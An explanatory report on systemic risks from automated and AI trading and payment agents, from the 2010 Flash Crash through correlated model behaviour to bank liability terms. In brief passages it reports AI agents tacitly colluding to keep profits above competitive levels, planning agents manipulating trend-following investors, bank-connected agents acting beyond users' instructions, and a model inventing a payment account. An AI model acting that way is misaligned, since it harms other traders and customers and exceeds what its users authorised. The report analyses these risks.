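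Kirilenko and colleagues worded their conclusions more cautiously over time. In a 2011 draft, they wrote that the fast traders had not triggered the crash but that their responses had made it worse. In the 2014 draft, they wrote that the fast traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the final version, accepted by a journal in 2016, their main finding is only that the fast traders' trading pattern did not change, and they draw no causal conclusion from comparing positions with prices. They had no data on orders that never led to trades, so they could not see which buy orders traders had withdrawn. Their study isn't independent support for the official account, because the CFTC and SEC had relied partly on an early version of it.

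In April 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead others about supply or demand and cancelling them before they can trade. Sarao had placed large sell orders for E-minis above the market price, and prosecutors alleged that these had helped cause the crash. CME Group (2015) responded that it and the regulators had concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash. That is hard to reconcile with the official account, in which the first of two liquidity crises took place in the E-mini. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea did not establish how much his orders had affected the crash.

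Aldrich and colleagues tested the allegation with millisecond records that included orders as well as trades. Sell orders far from the current price did pile up in the hour before the crash, as they would have if Sarao was spoofing. But on the days they examined, imbalances among such distant orders had almost no effect on later prices. They judged it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash and found the official explanation consistent with the data. They could not rule out that some firms' programs reacted to his orders by leaving the market. Even then, they argued, nobody could have foreseen that his trading would cause a crash, which would make the crash an accidental result of deliberate manipulation.

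Aldrich and colleagues also found a fault in the public data. Reports of SPY trades began to arrive late at almost the same time as the crash began, so traders saw increasingly old prices. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Firms may have left the market because they could no longer trust the data, then returned once the labels appeared. If so, the five-second pause contributed less to the recovery than is usually thought. But the heavy trading may equally have caused the delay, and Aldrich and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary.

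In a third study titled *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen propose that arbitrage between markets broke down. Normally, when heavy selling makes E-minis cheap, arbitrageurs buy them and sell SPY, so buyers of SPY indirectly help absorb the sale. If this link fails, the seller can rely only on buyers in the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen describe their evidence as suggestive.

The sell program is the best-supported trigger, but it was probably not enough to cause the crash alone. Prices would likely have fallen much less if the program had used a price floor or if more buyers had been present. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another flash crash depended on the ratio of fast traders using up liquidity to slower, long-term investors.

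### Price jumps too fast for anyone to see

The 2010 crash lasted long enough for people to watch it happen. *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (Johnson et al., 2013) looked for much shorter crashes and spikes in millisecond share-price data from January 2006 to February 2011. It counted cases where a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% in total, all in less than 1.5 seconds. It found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day.

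The statistical pattern of the events changed at durations a little under a second. Johnson and colleagues compared this with the roughly 650 milliseconds a chess grandmaster needs to notice a threat to the king. They concluded that below this scale people can no longer take part and markets enter an "all-machine" phase, in which crowds of programs using similar strategies trade in the same direction. In their simulation, such crowds produced sudden price jumps.

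Golub, Keane and Poon had offered a simpler explanation for such events in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). They studied the four most volatile months of a similar period and attributed the crashes mainly to market rules and aggressive use of the intermarket sweep order, which lets a trader buy or sell at several successive prices on one exchange without that exchange first checking for better prices elsewhere. One large order could therefore use up the few offers on a small exchange and make the price jump sharply without any feedback loop between programs.

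The definition also makes low-priced shares much more likely to qualify than high-priced ones. Ten moves of one cent in a $12 share add up to 0.83%, which is enough to count, while the same moves in a $100 share add up to only 0.1%. Since price data don't show who traded, the researchers inferred the crowds of programs from the speed and pattern of the jumps. Their count is good evidence that very fast price jumps were common, but weak evidence that feedback loops caused most of them.

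### The crypto liquidations of 10 and 11 October 2025

In cryptocurrency markets, the loop is part of the exchanges' published rules. Many traders there use perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. A trader who deposits $1,000 can typically hold a position worth $10,000 or more. If the position is ten times the deposit, a 10% fall in the coin's price uses up the deposit, so the exchange's program closes the position a little earlier, for example after a 9% fall. Closing a bet on rising prices means selling, which can lower the price further and force more sales, as the automatic sale of a borrower's pledge does. Traders who bought at similar prices with similar deposits have their positions closed at similar prices, so a small extra fall can trigger many sales at once.

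A fast fall can also make a trader lose more than the deposit. Suppose the price has dropped 12% by the time the program finds a buyer. The trader has lost $1,200 but deposited only $1,000, and someone on the other side of the market is owed the missing $200. The exchange first pays from an insurance fund. If the fund runs short, the exchange forcibly closes a winning position, usually one of the most profitable and most heavily leveraged, in a process called auto-deleveraging. On many exchanges, the winner in this example would receive $1,000 instead of $1,200.

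Auto-deleveraging closes a losing position against a winning one without a sale on the open market, which stops the loop at that point but can restart it elsewhere. A market-making firm may own $10 million of coins and hold a $10 million bet on falling prices, so that gains on one cancel losses on the other. If the exchange closes the bet, the firm still holds the coins but has no protection as they lose value. It will probably sell some of them or stop making offers, and either makes the fall worse.

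Exchanges used both procedures on a large scale on 10 and 11 October 2025. The data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced closures in 24 hours, affecting over 1.6 million traders, the largest total it had recorded. It thought the true figure was higher, because Binance, the biggest exchange, publishes at most one liquidation per second. The $19 billion is the size of the positions, which is much larger than the amount their owners lost. If every position had been ten times its owner's deposit, the deposits would have totaled about $1.9 billion. Actual ratios varied widely, so the total loss is uncertain.

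The trigger came from outside the crypto market. On 10 October President Trump threatened China with large new tariffs and later announced an extra 100% tariff on its goods. The S&P 500 closed 2.7% lower that day. Bitcoin fell about 14%, from about $122,000 to about $105,000, and many smaller coins fell much further.

Nobody can observe how far bitcoin would have fallen without forced selling, so we can't tell how much of the 14% fall was due to the news. The loop formula implies a g of about 0.7 if the news alone would have caused a 4% fall, and about 0.4 if it would have caused an 8% fall. The fall in shares is a poor guide, because bitcoin usually moves more than shares do and the tariff announcement came after the US stock market had closed.

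In 2010 the E-mini was nearly back to its earlier price by 3:08 p.m., less than half an hour after the low, as one would expect if the crash had little to do with news. Bitcoin regained only about a third of its fall over the following day, which suggests that the tariff news caused a substantial part of the drop. However, traders who had lost their deposits could no longer buy, which would also have slowed a recovery.

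On Binance, USDe, a token designed to be worth $1, also fell to about 65 cents while staying much closer to $1 elsewhere. Customers had pledged USDe to support their positions, and Binance's program valued these pledges using Binance's own prices. A shortage of buyers on that one exchange could therefore make a customer look unable to pay and trigger a liquidation. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation to customers hurt when USDe and two other tokens lost their normal value. It said the market as a whole had reached its low before that happened. If so, the faulty valuations added to the damage but did not start the crash.

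## What happens when many agents share a model or a way of learning

A crash needs many sellers at the same moment. In the crashes of 2010 and 2025, falling prices prompted many of them to sell, but agents can also act at the same time simply because they are alike. Two agents that use the same model, or that learned in the same way, may place the same order in the same second even if their owners have never heard of each other.

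### Why agents that never communicate can act together

A few suppliers train and sell foundation models, which are large general-purpose models, and many firms build their agents on the same one. If that model misreads an ambiguous sentence in a central bank's statement as a hint of higher interest rates, agents at fifty firms may sell bonds within seconds of each other. When the supplier updates the model overnight, every agent that relies on it may behave differently in the morning, so Nagaraj and Lee treat a bad update as one shock that hits all the agents together.

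Agents built on different models may still use the same data, so a wrong price in a popular feed can mislead all of them. Their goals also overlap. Many fund managers want to avoid losing more than a set amount in a month, and agents told to stay within that limit will all cut their holdings when markets turn volatile. Programs that learn by trial and error can also learn the same harmful behavior from similar experience, even if each one trains alone.

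None of this requires messages between agents, though they can also affect each other through prices, as they did in the flash crash.

A market can lose variety in the models its firms use even when every firm chooses well. Switching to the most accurate model is sensible for one firm, but if all its competitors switch too, they will all share that model's remaining mistakes.

### How a small correlation adds up

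Suppose N agents each place an order in the same minute. Count purchases as positive and sales as negative, and let each agent's order vary around zero with variance σ². The correlation between any two agents' orders is ρ (rho), which is 0 if the orders are unrelated and 1 if they always match. Then:

Variance of the average order = σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

This follows from adding the N variances, each σ², and the N(N − 1) covariances, each ρσ², then dividing by N². As N grows, the agents' individual differences cancel out and the 1/N term shrinks, leaving the ρ term, which comes from what the agents have in common.

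The table shows the results for 1,000 agents whose individual orders have a standard deviation (σ) of $10,000. "Typical" means one standard deviation.

| Correlation (ρ) | Variance of the average order | Typical average order | Typical total imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001σ² | $316 | $316,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.1009σ² | $3,176 | $3.18 million |
| 0.5 | 0.5005σ² | $7,075 | $7.07 million |

A correlation of 0.1 makes the typical imbalance between buying and selling ten times as large. Suppose other traders can absorb an imbalance of $1 million a minute without much change in the price. If the imbalances follow a bell curve, unrelated agents will exceed that amount in about one minute out of 600, and agents with a correlation of 0.1 in about three minutes out of four.

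Adding more agents hardly helps when their orders are correlated. With a million agents, the typical size of the average order falls to $10 if the orders are unrelated, but only to $3,162 if their correlation is 0.1. Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for extreme losses: when agents share a model, the average loss in the worst cases stays above a fixed level, however many agents there are. The proof assumes that the shared model can fail everywhere at once, so it can't show how often real models fail this way.

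A correlation of 0.1 is also hard to notice, because one agent's order explains only 1% of the variation in another's. Two firms that compared their agents might reasonably conclude that the agents had little in common.

The formula treats ρ as fixed, but ρ may rise in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee describe agents that give more weight to other agents' actions under stress, which makes them act alike even without a common shock. If ρ rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the typical imbalance would more than double. Measurements from calm days would then understate the danger, as they do for the feedback loop.

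Agents are sometimes right to act alike. If a company admits to fraud, every agent should sell its shares and the price should fall. Acting alike causes harm when agents share an error, or when they all trade in the same direction faster than anyone can take the other side.

### Simulated investors deciding whether to leave a fund

The formula takes the correlation as given, and only experiments can show what it might be. In *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper from May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues compared two kinds of AI investor in a simulated fund. Of the fund's 50 investors, 30 must decide whether to withdraw their money early.

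An investor who leaves the fund gets back 1, while one who stays earns up to twice θ, a measure of how well the fund's investments are doing. The researchers varied θ from 0.4 to 1. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so each investor who leaves reduces what remains for those who stay.

With θ at 0.6, the payoff from staying is 1.20 if nobody else leaves but about 0.79 if the other 29 do. Staying and leaving have equal payoffs when 20 others leave, so each agent has to guess what the rest will do. Leaving is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.77. Between those values, everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes in theory.

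The first kind of investor used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a score for each action in each situation, updates it after every payoff, and more and more often chooses the action with the highest score. The researchers trained 30 such investors over 500,000 plays of the game and repeated the whole training 25 times. For the second kind, they used 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model, and asked each one in a separate request to choose once. Every copy received the same description of the game, with the randomness setting at zero. They ran this three times.

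The Q-learners and the language-model investors both behaved as theory predicts when θ was very low or very high. In the middle range, the Q-learners all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The language-model investors split. In their written reasoning, those that stayed expected the others to settle on the outcome that was best for everyone, while those that withdrew their money prepared for the worst case or assumed that the rest were equally likely to stay or leave.

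This is good evidence that copies of one model don't always act alike. Anand and colleagues attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between requests, which led the model to choose different valid ways to think about the problem. But the split appeared only where the game had no single right answer, and an ordinary trading instruction may leave less room for disagreement. A fund manager's guidance could also push every copy towards the same answer.

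Variety did not improve the result here either. For values of θ between 0.56 and 0.77, the Q-learners all stayed, which was best for the group, while some of the language-model investors left and imposed costs on the rest.

The Q-learners did much worse when the researchers added the risk of default. In this version, an investor who stays receives the full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which leaves the average payoff unchanged. The language-model investors behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learners left far too often, even at values of θ where staying pays more on average whatever the others do.

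Anand and colleagues explain this with the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody else leaves. Staying pays 2 four times out of five, an average of 1.6, while leaving always pays 1. Each default cuts the program's score for staying by 10%, so five defaults in a row lower it from 1.6 to about 0.94, and the program switches to leaving. It then tries staying less and less as training goes on, so it may never learn that staying was better.

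At these odds, five defaults in a row happen about once in 4,000 tries, which is often enough to matter in training this long. Each default hits every investor who stayed, so they all learn the wrong lesson at the same time. Once some of them leave, staying pays less for the others, which lowers their scores too.

In a third version, each investor received a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ instead of the true value. The language-model investors now all reasoned that they should leave if their estimate fell below a certain threshold. With θ at 0.55, 16 left and 14 stayed, because their estimates differed. With the less accurate estimates, the Q-learners still left too often but no longer all at once. In both cases, small differences in information kept the investors from all making the same choice together, which suggests that varied data may matter as much as varied models.

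The results come from one language model playing a game with a single decision, whereas real investors can watch others leave over several days and change their minds. The researchers used a second language model to sort the first model's written reasoning into categories, and that reasoning may not reflect how the first model reached its choice. The main findings still held when the researchers removed the financial setting from the instructions.

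### Agents that learn not to compete

A shared way of learning can also harm other traders without causing a crash. Suppose two funds know that a share trading at $100 is worth $110. If they compete, both buy quickly, the price soon approaches $110, and neither earns much. If both buy slowly, the price stays low for longer and both earn more, at the expense of the people who sell to them too cheaply. Fund managers who agreed to do this would be colluding.

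Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that Q-learning programs can collude without any agreement. In their simulated market, programs with inside knowledge of an asset's value learned to trade less aggressively and kept their profits above the competitive level. Anand and colleagues count this study among several in which algorithms came to collude without communicating, including one in which language models set prices.

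Dou, Goldstein and Ji describe two ways that trading programs can end up competing less. In some conditions, the programs learn to retaliate. If the price shows that one of them has traded heavily, the others trade heavily too, which wipes out the profit until they all hold back again. In other conditions, the programs make a learning error much like the hot stove effect. A program trades heavily, loses money by chance and drops that strategy, even though it would have been profitable on average. Since all the programs learn in the same way, they all drop it, and the lack of competition raises their profits.

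In the ECB simulation, by contrast, the shared error cost the learners money. A firm has much more reason to investigate an agent that keeps losing money than one that makes unusually steady profits, especially if it doesn't know that its competitors' agents are holding back too. Such collusion is also hard to classify under the earlier test for an accident, which was whether the operator would have stopped the action if shown it beforehand. Nobody intended the harm, but an operator who saw the profits might let the agent continue.

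How far this carries over to real markets is uncertain. Q-learners in simulations can play the same game hundreds of thousands of times, while real markets keep changing as competitors arrive and rules shift. Firms are also unlikely to let an agent learn from scratch with real money, though they could train one on simulated or past prices.

Agents that plan ahead may be more worrying. *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) describes more recent research by Dou and Goldstein, which concludes that better-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors. These investors buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen.

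Planning by agents could push a share's price further above its value. Suppose a share is worth $110. An agent that looks only at the share's value will stop buying at that price. An agent that also predicts other traders' responses might keep buying, because it expects trend-followers to push the price to $120 and plans to sell to them there. If ten agents make the same calculation, the price overshoots further, and all ten try to sell near the top. "Manipulate" normally implies a person with a plan, but here the plan could come from an agent whose owner asked only for good returns.

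### Whether language models follow the crowd

Herding means copying others and ignoring one's own information. People often herd, and this can contribute to price bubbles, so language models that resisted herding could make markets steadier.

There is some evidence that simulated traders run by language models copy one another less than people do. In 2009 the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published an experiment in which people received private hints about an asset's value, saw earlier trades, and then chose whether to buy, sell or do nothing. When other economists repeated it with 32 simulated traders in place of people, the simulated traders mostly followed their own hints and paid less attention to the crowd than people had. However, the models did herd when they were told explicitly to maximise profit and copying others was profitable. Each simulated trader's decision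 was the average of answers from four language models, which would have smoothed out some of the differences between the models.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports a similar pattern in experimental asset markets. The models relied more on the asset's underlying value than people did, and they did not produce the large bubbles common in human experiments. This held when the researchers added dividend shocks and when they gave the models experience of earlier rounds.

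These results are encouraging about bubbles but less so about correlated behaviour. In the herding experiment, each trader had a different hint, so traders who trusted their own information made different choices. In a real market, many agents may read the same news with the same model, so they could all sell at the same moment even if each ignored what the others were doing.

The same experiments also suggest that language models vary less than people do. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, the strategies the models wrote down differed less than those of human traders. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) also found less variety among models than among people in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, which used laboratory markets where each model's decision affected the market the others faced next. So the models in the ECB experiment may have been more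 varied than Q-learners but less varied than human investors would have been.

How similarly agents behave depends partly on what their users ask for. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) gave language-model traders different strategies in a simulated stock market and found that they followed them consistently. Copies of the same model can therefore trade in opposite ways, with one buying shares that look cheap after a fall and another selling them because the price is dropping. But if most customers of a trading app enter roughly the same request, their agents will trade alike because they follow instructions reliably.

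Making agents more varied would not remove every risk, because different kinds of agents can also interact harmfully. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) presents thought experiments about an electricity market run partly by trading agents. Two involve herding and unspoken collusion, but in another, agents of different kinds interact and produce chaotic prices. The flash crash of 2010 is a real case in which programs with very different designs made each other's effects worse.

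### The Bank of England's diagnosis

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued at an ECB conference in June 2026 that agents that respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). She was especially concerned about agents whose objectives drift from their original goals or from public policy. She added that checking whether each firm uses its models well is no longer enough, and that authorities also have to ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what the agents do together.

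That is the right question given the arithmetic above. A firm can test its own agent thoroughly and learn nothing about ρ, which also depends on other firms' agents.

Breeden was describing a future risk. She acknowledged that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though she thought this could change quickly. Gong expects agents to remain supervised assistants in the near term. Supervision would slow trading, but trades would still be correlated if traders at many firms received the same advice from the same model and usually accepted it.

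Jonathan Hall has given similar warnings for longer. In May 2024 he warned that "deep trading agents" could collude in ways that evade detection or make volatility worse, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that in October 2025 he told British MPs that the Bank of England saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, though he named herding as a possible one.

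According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), Hall warned in his November 2026 speech, *Principals and Agents*, that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji give some support to his worry about collusion. The danger to liquidity is greater if market-making agents share a model. One firm that withdraws its offers after an odd price move barely affects the market, but if twenty firms use the same model and all withdraw at once, sellers may find no buyers.

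The Bank has begun to test these ideas. It told Parliament in April 2026 that its work on trading agents would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. In the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. The researchers want to compare these agents with rule-based programs, find out what makes them act alike, and see whether they amplify market stress. Breeden said the work could also explore safeguards, including a way to stop trading across the whole market.

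So far nobody appears to have traced a market crash to agents that shared a model. *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes Breeden's warning as one about plausible future harm.

The nearest precedent is the crash of October 1987, when US share prices fell by more than 20% in a day. Many large investors were following similar rules, known as portfolio insurance, for selling stock futures as prices fell. A presidential task force gave these sales a large part of the blame. Some economists doubted this, partly because prices also fell steeply in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance.

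The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance about language-model agents, because few regulated firms have yet let them trade with broad autonomy. Investigators might also struggle to recognise such a crash, because account-level trading records like those from 2010 would not show that fifty accounts had relied on the same language model.

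## Payment and shopping agents: mistaken transfers and who bears the loss

A payment agent can lose a household's rent money in one mistaken transfer, whereas trading accidents mainly hurt firms and investors. Whether the household gets the money back depends on which payment system carried the transfer and whether the law treats the customer as having authorised it.

### From an instruction to a final payment

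Suppose someone tells an agent, "Pay Sam the 200 I owe him for the tickets." The agent interprets the request, chooses a payee and an amount, and submits an order. The user's bank checks the order and authorises it. In settlement, the money moves to the payee's bank, and the payment eventually becomes final.

Errors of interpretation are the hardest to catch because the resulting order is valid and nothing looks wrong to the bank. An agent may pay the wrong Sam when the user knows two, or send 200 dollars when the user meant euros. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a trading signal can be wrong without moving any assets, whereas a payment instruction changes people's rights and obligations.

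A language model can also make up payment details. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small office shop for about a month. For a time, Claude told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. Such a payment normally fails, but if an invented account number belongs to a stranger, the stranger may get the money.

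An agent can pay the wrong amount by confusing units. Payment software often records amounts in a currency's smallest unit, so $200 becomes 20,000 cents, and an agent that sends 20,000 to a system that takes amounts in dollars pays a hundred times too much. This mistake is easier to make with cryptocurrency because tokens differ in their number of decimal places. If an agent converts an amount to the smallest unit using nine decimal places for a token that has six, it sends a thousand times too much.

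Duplicate payments usually start with a lost confirmation. The agent sends an order, the connection drops, and the agent can't tell whether the payment processor received it. If the processor did receive it, retrying pays twice. Programmers prevent this by giving each order a unique reference and reusing it on every retry, so the processor carries out the order only once. The protection fails if a language-model agent restarts the task and creates a new reference.

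An agent can also lose track of what it has already done. A language-model agent keeps much of its working information only in the text of its current session. If the session ends before the agent saves that text, the agent may pay a bill twice or misjudge how much money it holds.

The bank's own check catches few of these errors. According to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, a bank needs to confirm that it is dealing with the right person, that the right agent is acting for them, that the agent has permission, and that the customer meant it to do what it did. A password doesn't show what the customer meant. One banker in the article built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank would notice that the activity wasn't his.

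### How far a payment can be undone

A mistaken payment that can be a nuisance on a credit card can be a permanent loss on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator.

| Payment method | When it becomes hard to reverse | What the payer can do about a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | Weeks or months after the purchase | Dispute a duplicate, a wrong amount or missing goods through the card issuer |
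| US batch transfer (ACH) | After about five banking days | Ask the bank to reverse a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong payee |
| Instant bank transfer | Within seconds | Ask the bank to request the money back, which usually requires the recipient's consent |
| Blockchain transfer | Within seconds or minutes | Ask the recipient, if anyone knows who that is |

Even card disputes only partly cover agents' mistakes. If an agent orders the wrong printer and the shop delivers it as described, the shop has done nothing wrong, so the customer has to rely on a right to return it. A reversal of a batch transfer can also fail if the recipient has already withdrawn the money. Blockchain transfers are generally final, with the partial exception that the companies behind some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, though they do this mainly for crime and sanctions.

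Finality limits what the payment system can do, but a court may still order the recipient to return the money. In August 2020 Citibank meant to pass on about $8 million of interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but instead sent them nearly $900 million of its own money. Three people had approved the payment. Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million, and in 2021 a judge ruled that they could. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2022. Someone whose agent has paid a stranger rarely knows who has the money and can afford two years of litigation, as Citibank did.

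### Lobstar Wilde, 22 February 2026

Lobstar Wilde was an experimental trading bot built by Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, Pash gave it a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to make no mistakes. Its goal was to become a millionaire. He also gave it a social media account and wrote that he had focused more on giving it desires and autonomy than on guardrails.

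Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR and sent the bot 5% of the supply. LOBSTAR was a memecoin, a token that has value only because people want to trade it. The bot began giving small amounts to people who asked for help, often adding an insult. On 22 February a user asked for 4 SOL, claiming that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster. The bot tried to send about $300 worth of LOBSTAR but sent all the LOBSTAR it held, 52 to 53 million tokens.

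SolanaFloor valued the transfer at about $441,000 by multiplying the market price by the number of tokens. In a post that HODL FM reproduced, the bot put the value at a quarter of a million dollars. The Czech site SMARTmania gave about £185,000, which is close to the bot's figure. The price was changing fast, so the estimates may differ only because they use prices from different moments.

None of these figures is what the recipient could get. Within about fifteen minutes he sold tokens for around $40,000, about 9% of the $441,000, because there were too few buyers for so many tokens. SolanaFloor reports that he sold the full amount, but Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) says he sold only part. If Whale Alert is right, the tokens were worth more than $40,000 to him, but the $441,000 still overstates what anyone could have raised that afternoon.

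The blockchain records the transfer but not the reason for it. The most detailed explanation comes from Pash, and no independent investigator appears to have confirmed it. He wrote that an earlier session had crashed because the name of a software tool was too long, which prevented the bot from saving its recent memory. After the restart it still had its personality and long-term notes, but no record that it already owned a huge number of tokens. It bought a small amount to give away, checked its balance, treated all 52 million tokens as the new purchase and sent them.

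A user called Branch suggested instead that the bot had meant to send 52,439 tokens and misplaced the decimal point by three digits. This theory is unconfirmed and looks weaker than Pash's, which explains why the bot sent its full balance. Under Branch's theory, the mistaken amount would have equaled that balance only by coincidence. Branch also said that LOBSTAR uses six decimals while USDC, a dollar-linked token, uses nine, but USDC on Solana also uses six.

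OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an incident record with a machine-written summary, attributes the transfer to the bot misreading the request. According to Pash, the bot interpreted the request correctly, since it regularly sent small gifts to strangers, but had lost track of its holdings. The two explanations call for different fixes. Better language understanding would not have helped with the error Pash describes, but comparing the balance before and after the purchase would have.

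Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The attention did bring in trading fees, and the bot's wallet reportedly held more than $300,000 by the end of the weekend. This income could have been a motive, but it does not show that the transfer was intentional. The case is also a poor guide to how much such accidents cost, because the lost tokens had been a gift and the mistake brought in money.

### Experiments with agents that pay and shop

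Lobstar Wilde is one case with an unusual design, so controlled tests are more useful for judging how payment agents behave in general. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), published by the Bank for International Settlements, Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai tested whether a general-purpose language model could manage the cash a bank needs for the large payments it sends other banks throughout the day. A bank that pays everything at once may have nothing left for an urgent payment, but waiting too long holds up the other banks.

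The researchers described simulated situations to a ChatGPT reasoning model, including sudden shortages and payments that competed for the same cash. Without special training, the model mostly recommended what a careful cash manager would do, which was to keep a reserve, put urgent payments first and try to limit delay. For instance, it is sensible to hold back $2 million of routine payments when $10 million is available and there is a fair chance of an urgent $10 million payment.

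This is evidence of good judgment in a few simplified situations where the model only gave advice, and it can't reveal rare errors. To be 95% confident that an agent makes a mistake in fewer than one payment in 1,000, a tester needs to see about 3,000 independent payments without a mistake, because (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. An agent that passes a few dozen tests could still send a wrong payment every week in a busy firm.

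In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer agent had a request, such as a meal with particular dishes. It searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. The researchers scored the outcome by how well the purchase met the customer's needs, minus its price.

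The best models came close to the ideal result when the search step returned the right businesses, but results worsened as the market grew. The models also strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave speed of response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. If ten offers arrive in random order and an agent always takes the first, it picks the best one 10% of the time.

Such a purchase looks normal to a bank or a shop, because the agent pays the correct amount to a real seller for something close to what the customer asked for. By the earlier test, the purchase is an accident if the customer would have stopped it after seeing the other offers. The loss on each purchase is small and easy to miss, and the customer has nothing to dispute. Bansal and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers better.

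### The reports of agents inside bank accounts

In October 2026 many Americans heard that rogue AI agents were in their bank accounts. The story came from *Scoop* (Madison Mills, 2026), a report published by the news site Axios on 22 October. Citing unnamed sources, it said that major banks had detected unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts, and that some seemed to act independently of their users' instructions.

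"Unauthorised" here mostly meant that the bank had not approved the agent. Typically, a customer had given an agent their username and password, which breaks most banks' rules. Madison Mills told CBS News that the agents were not hacking or draining accounts, and were largely doing what their users had asked. As an example of an agent exceeding its instructions, she described one that phoned a bank to complain without consulting the account holder.

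The CBS article rests mainly on an interview with the Axios reporter, so it clarifies the Axios account but doesn't independently confirm it. TheBlaze (2026) later went further, writing that some agents appeared to have entered accounts without permission. CBS had reported that agents took unapproved actions, but not that they broke into accounts. Morgan Stanley denied seeing any rogue agents on its platforms.

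One of the few figures comes from Charles Schwab, whose chief executive said the broker blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move client money, according to National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. That is a very small number for a firm with tens of millions of accounts, but it includes only the attempts Schwab recognised, and an agent using a customer's own login is hard to recognise.

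The banks also had commercial reasons for alarm. According to National Law Review, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could automatically move savings from checking accounts paying about 0.1% to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. One estimate put the possible cost to banks at $47 billion a year. The banks' safety concerns may still be valid, but a bank that blocks outside agents also protects its low-interest deposits.

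Most large banks now accept read-only access or are moving towards it, which lets an agent see balances and spending but not move money. This removes the risk of a mistaken transfer, but it also makes a payment agent much less useful.

### What banks and brokers put in their terms

The banks also rewrote their contracts. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November 2026 and affect millions of customers, according to a *Wired* report relayed by Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*. Wells Fargo's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), tells customers that the bank may treat requests from an outside AI tool as if the customer had made them directly. According to National Law Review, the full clause is stricter: customers use agents at their own risk, and the bank regards every transaction an agent starts as authorised and accepts no duty to monitor agents.

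JPMorgan Chase's version, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, treats a customer who gives an agent access as having authorised everything it does. Citibank, Citizens and PNC have made similar changes, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. TechRadar adds that Citibank customers face no extra liability when they use the bank's own AI tools.

These clauses extend an older rule about people. The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already made customers responsible for transactions by anyone they appointed to use an account, "including those you did not want or intend". The comparison is imperfect because an agent with the customer's password can do everything the customer can, whereas Wells Fargo offers tools to restrict what an appointed person can do and requires each one to have a separate login.

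Brokers that let customers connect agents have made much the same choice. In an article carried by Boston 25 News, the comparison site Finder reviewed the disclosures of five US platforms and found that all of them leave the investment risk with the customer. Robinhood's customers assume all risk for an agent's trades, and the firm does not supervise or audit the agents they connect. Customers of Composer, SoFi's partner, bear the risk even of departures from the logic of their chosen strategy. Webull accepts no liability for losses from automated decisions. It connects agents to the customer's main account, while Robinhood and Coinbase use separate accounts.

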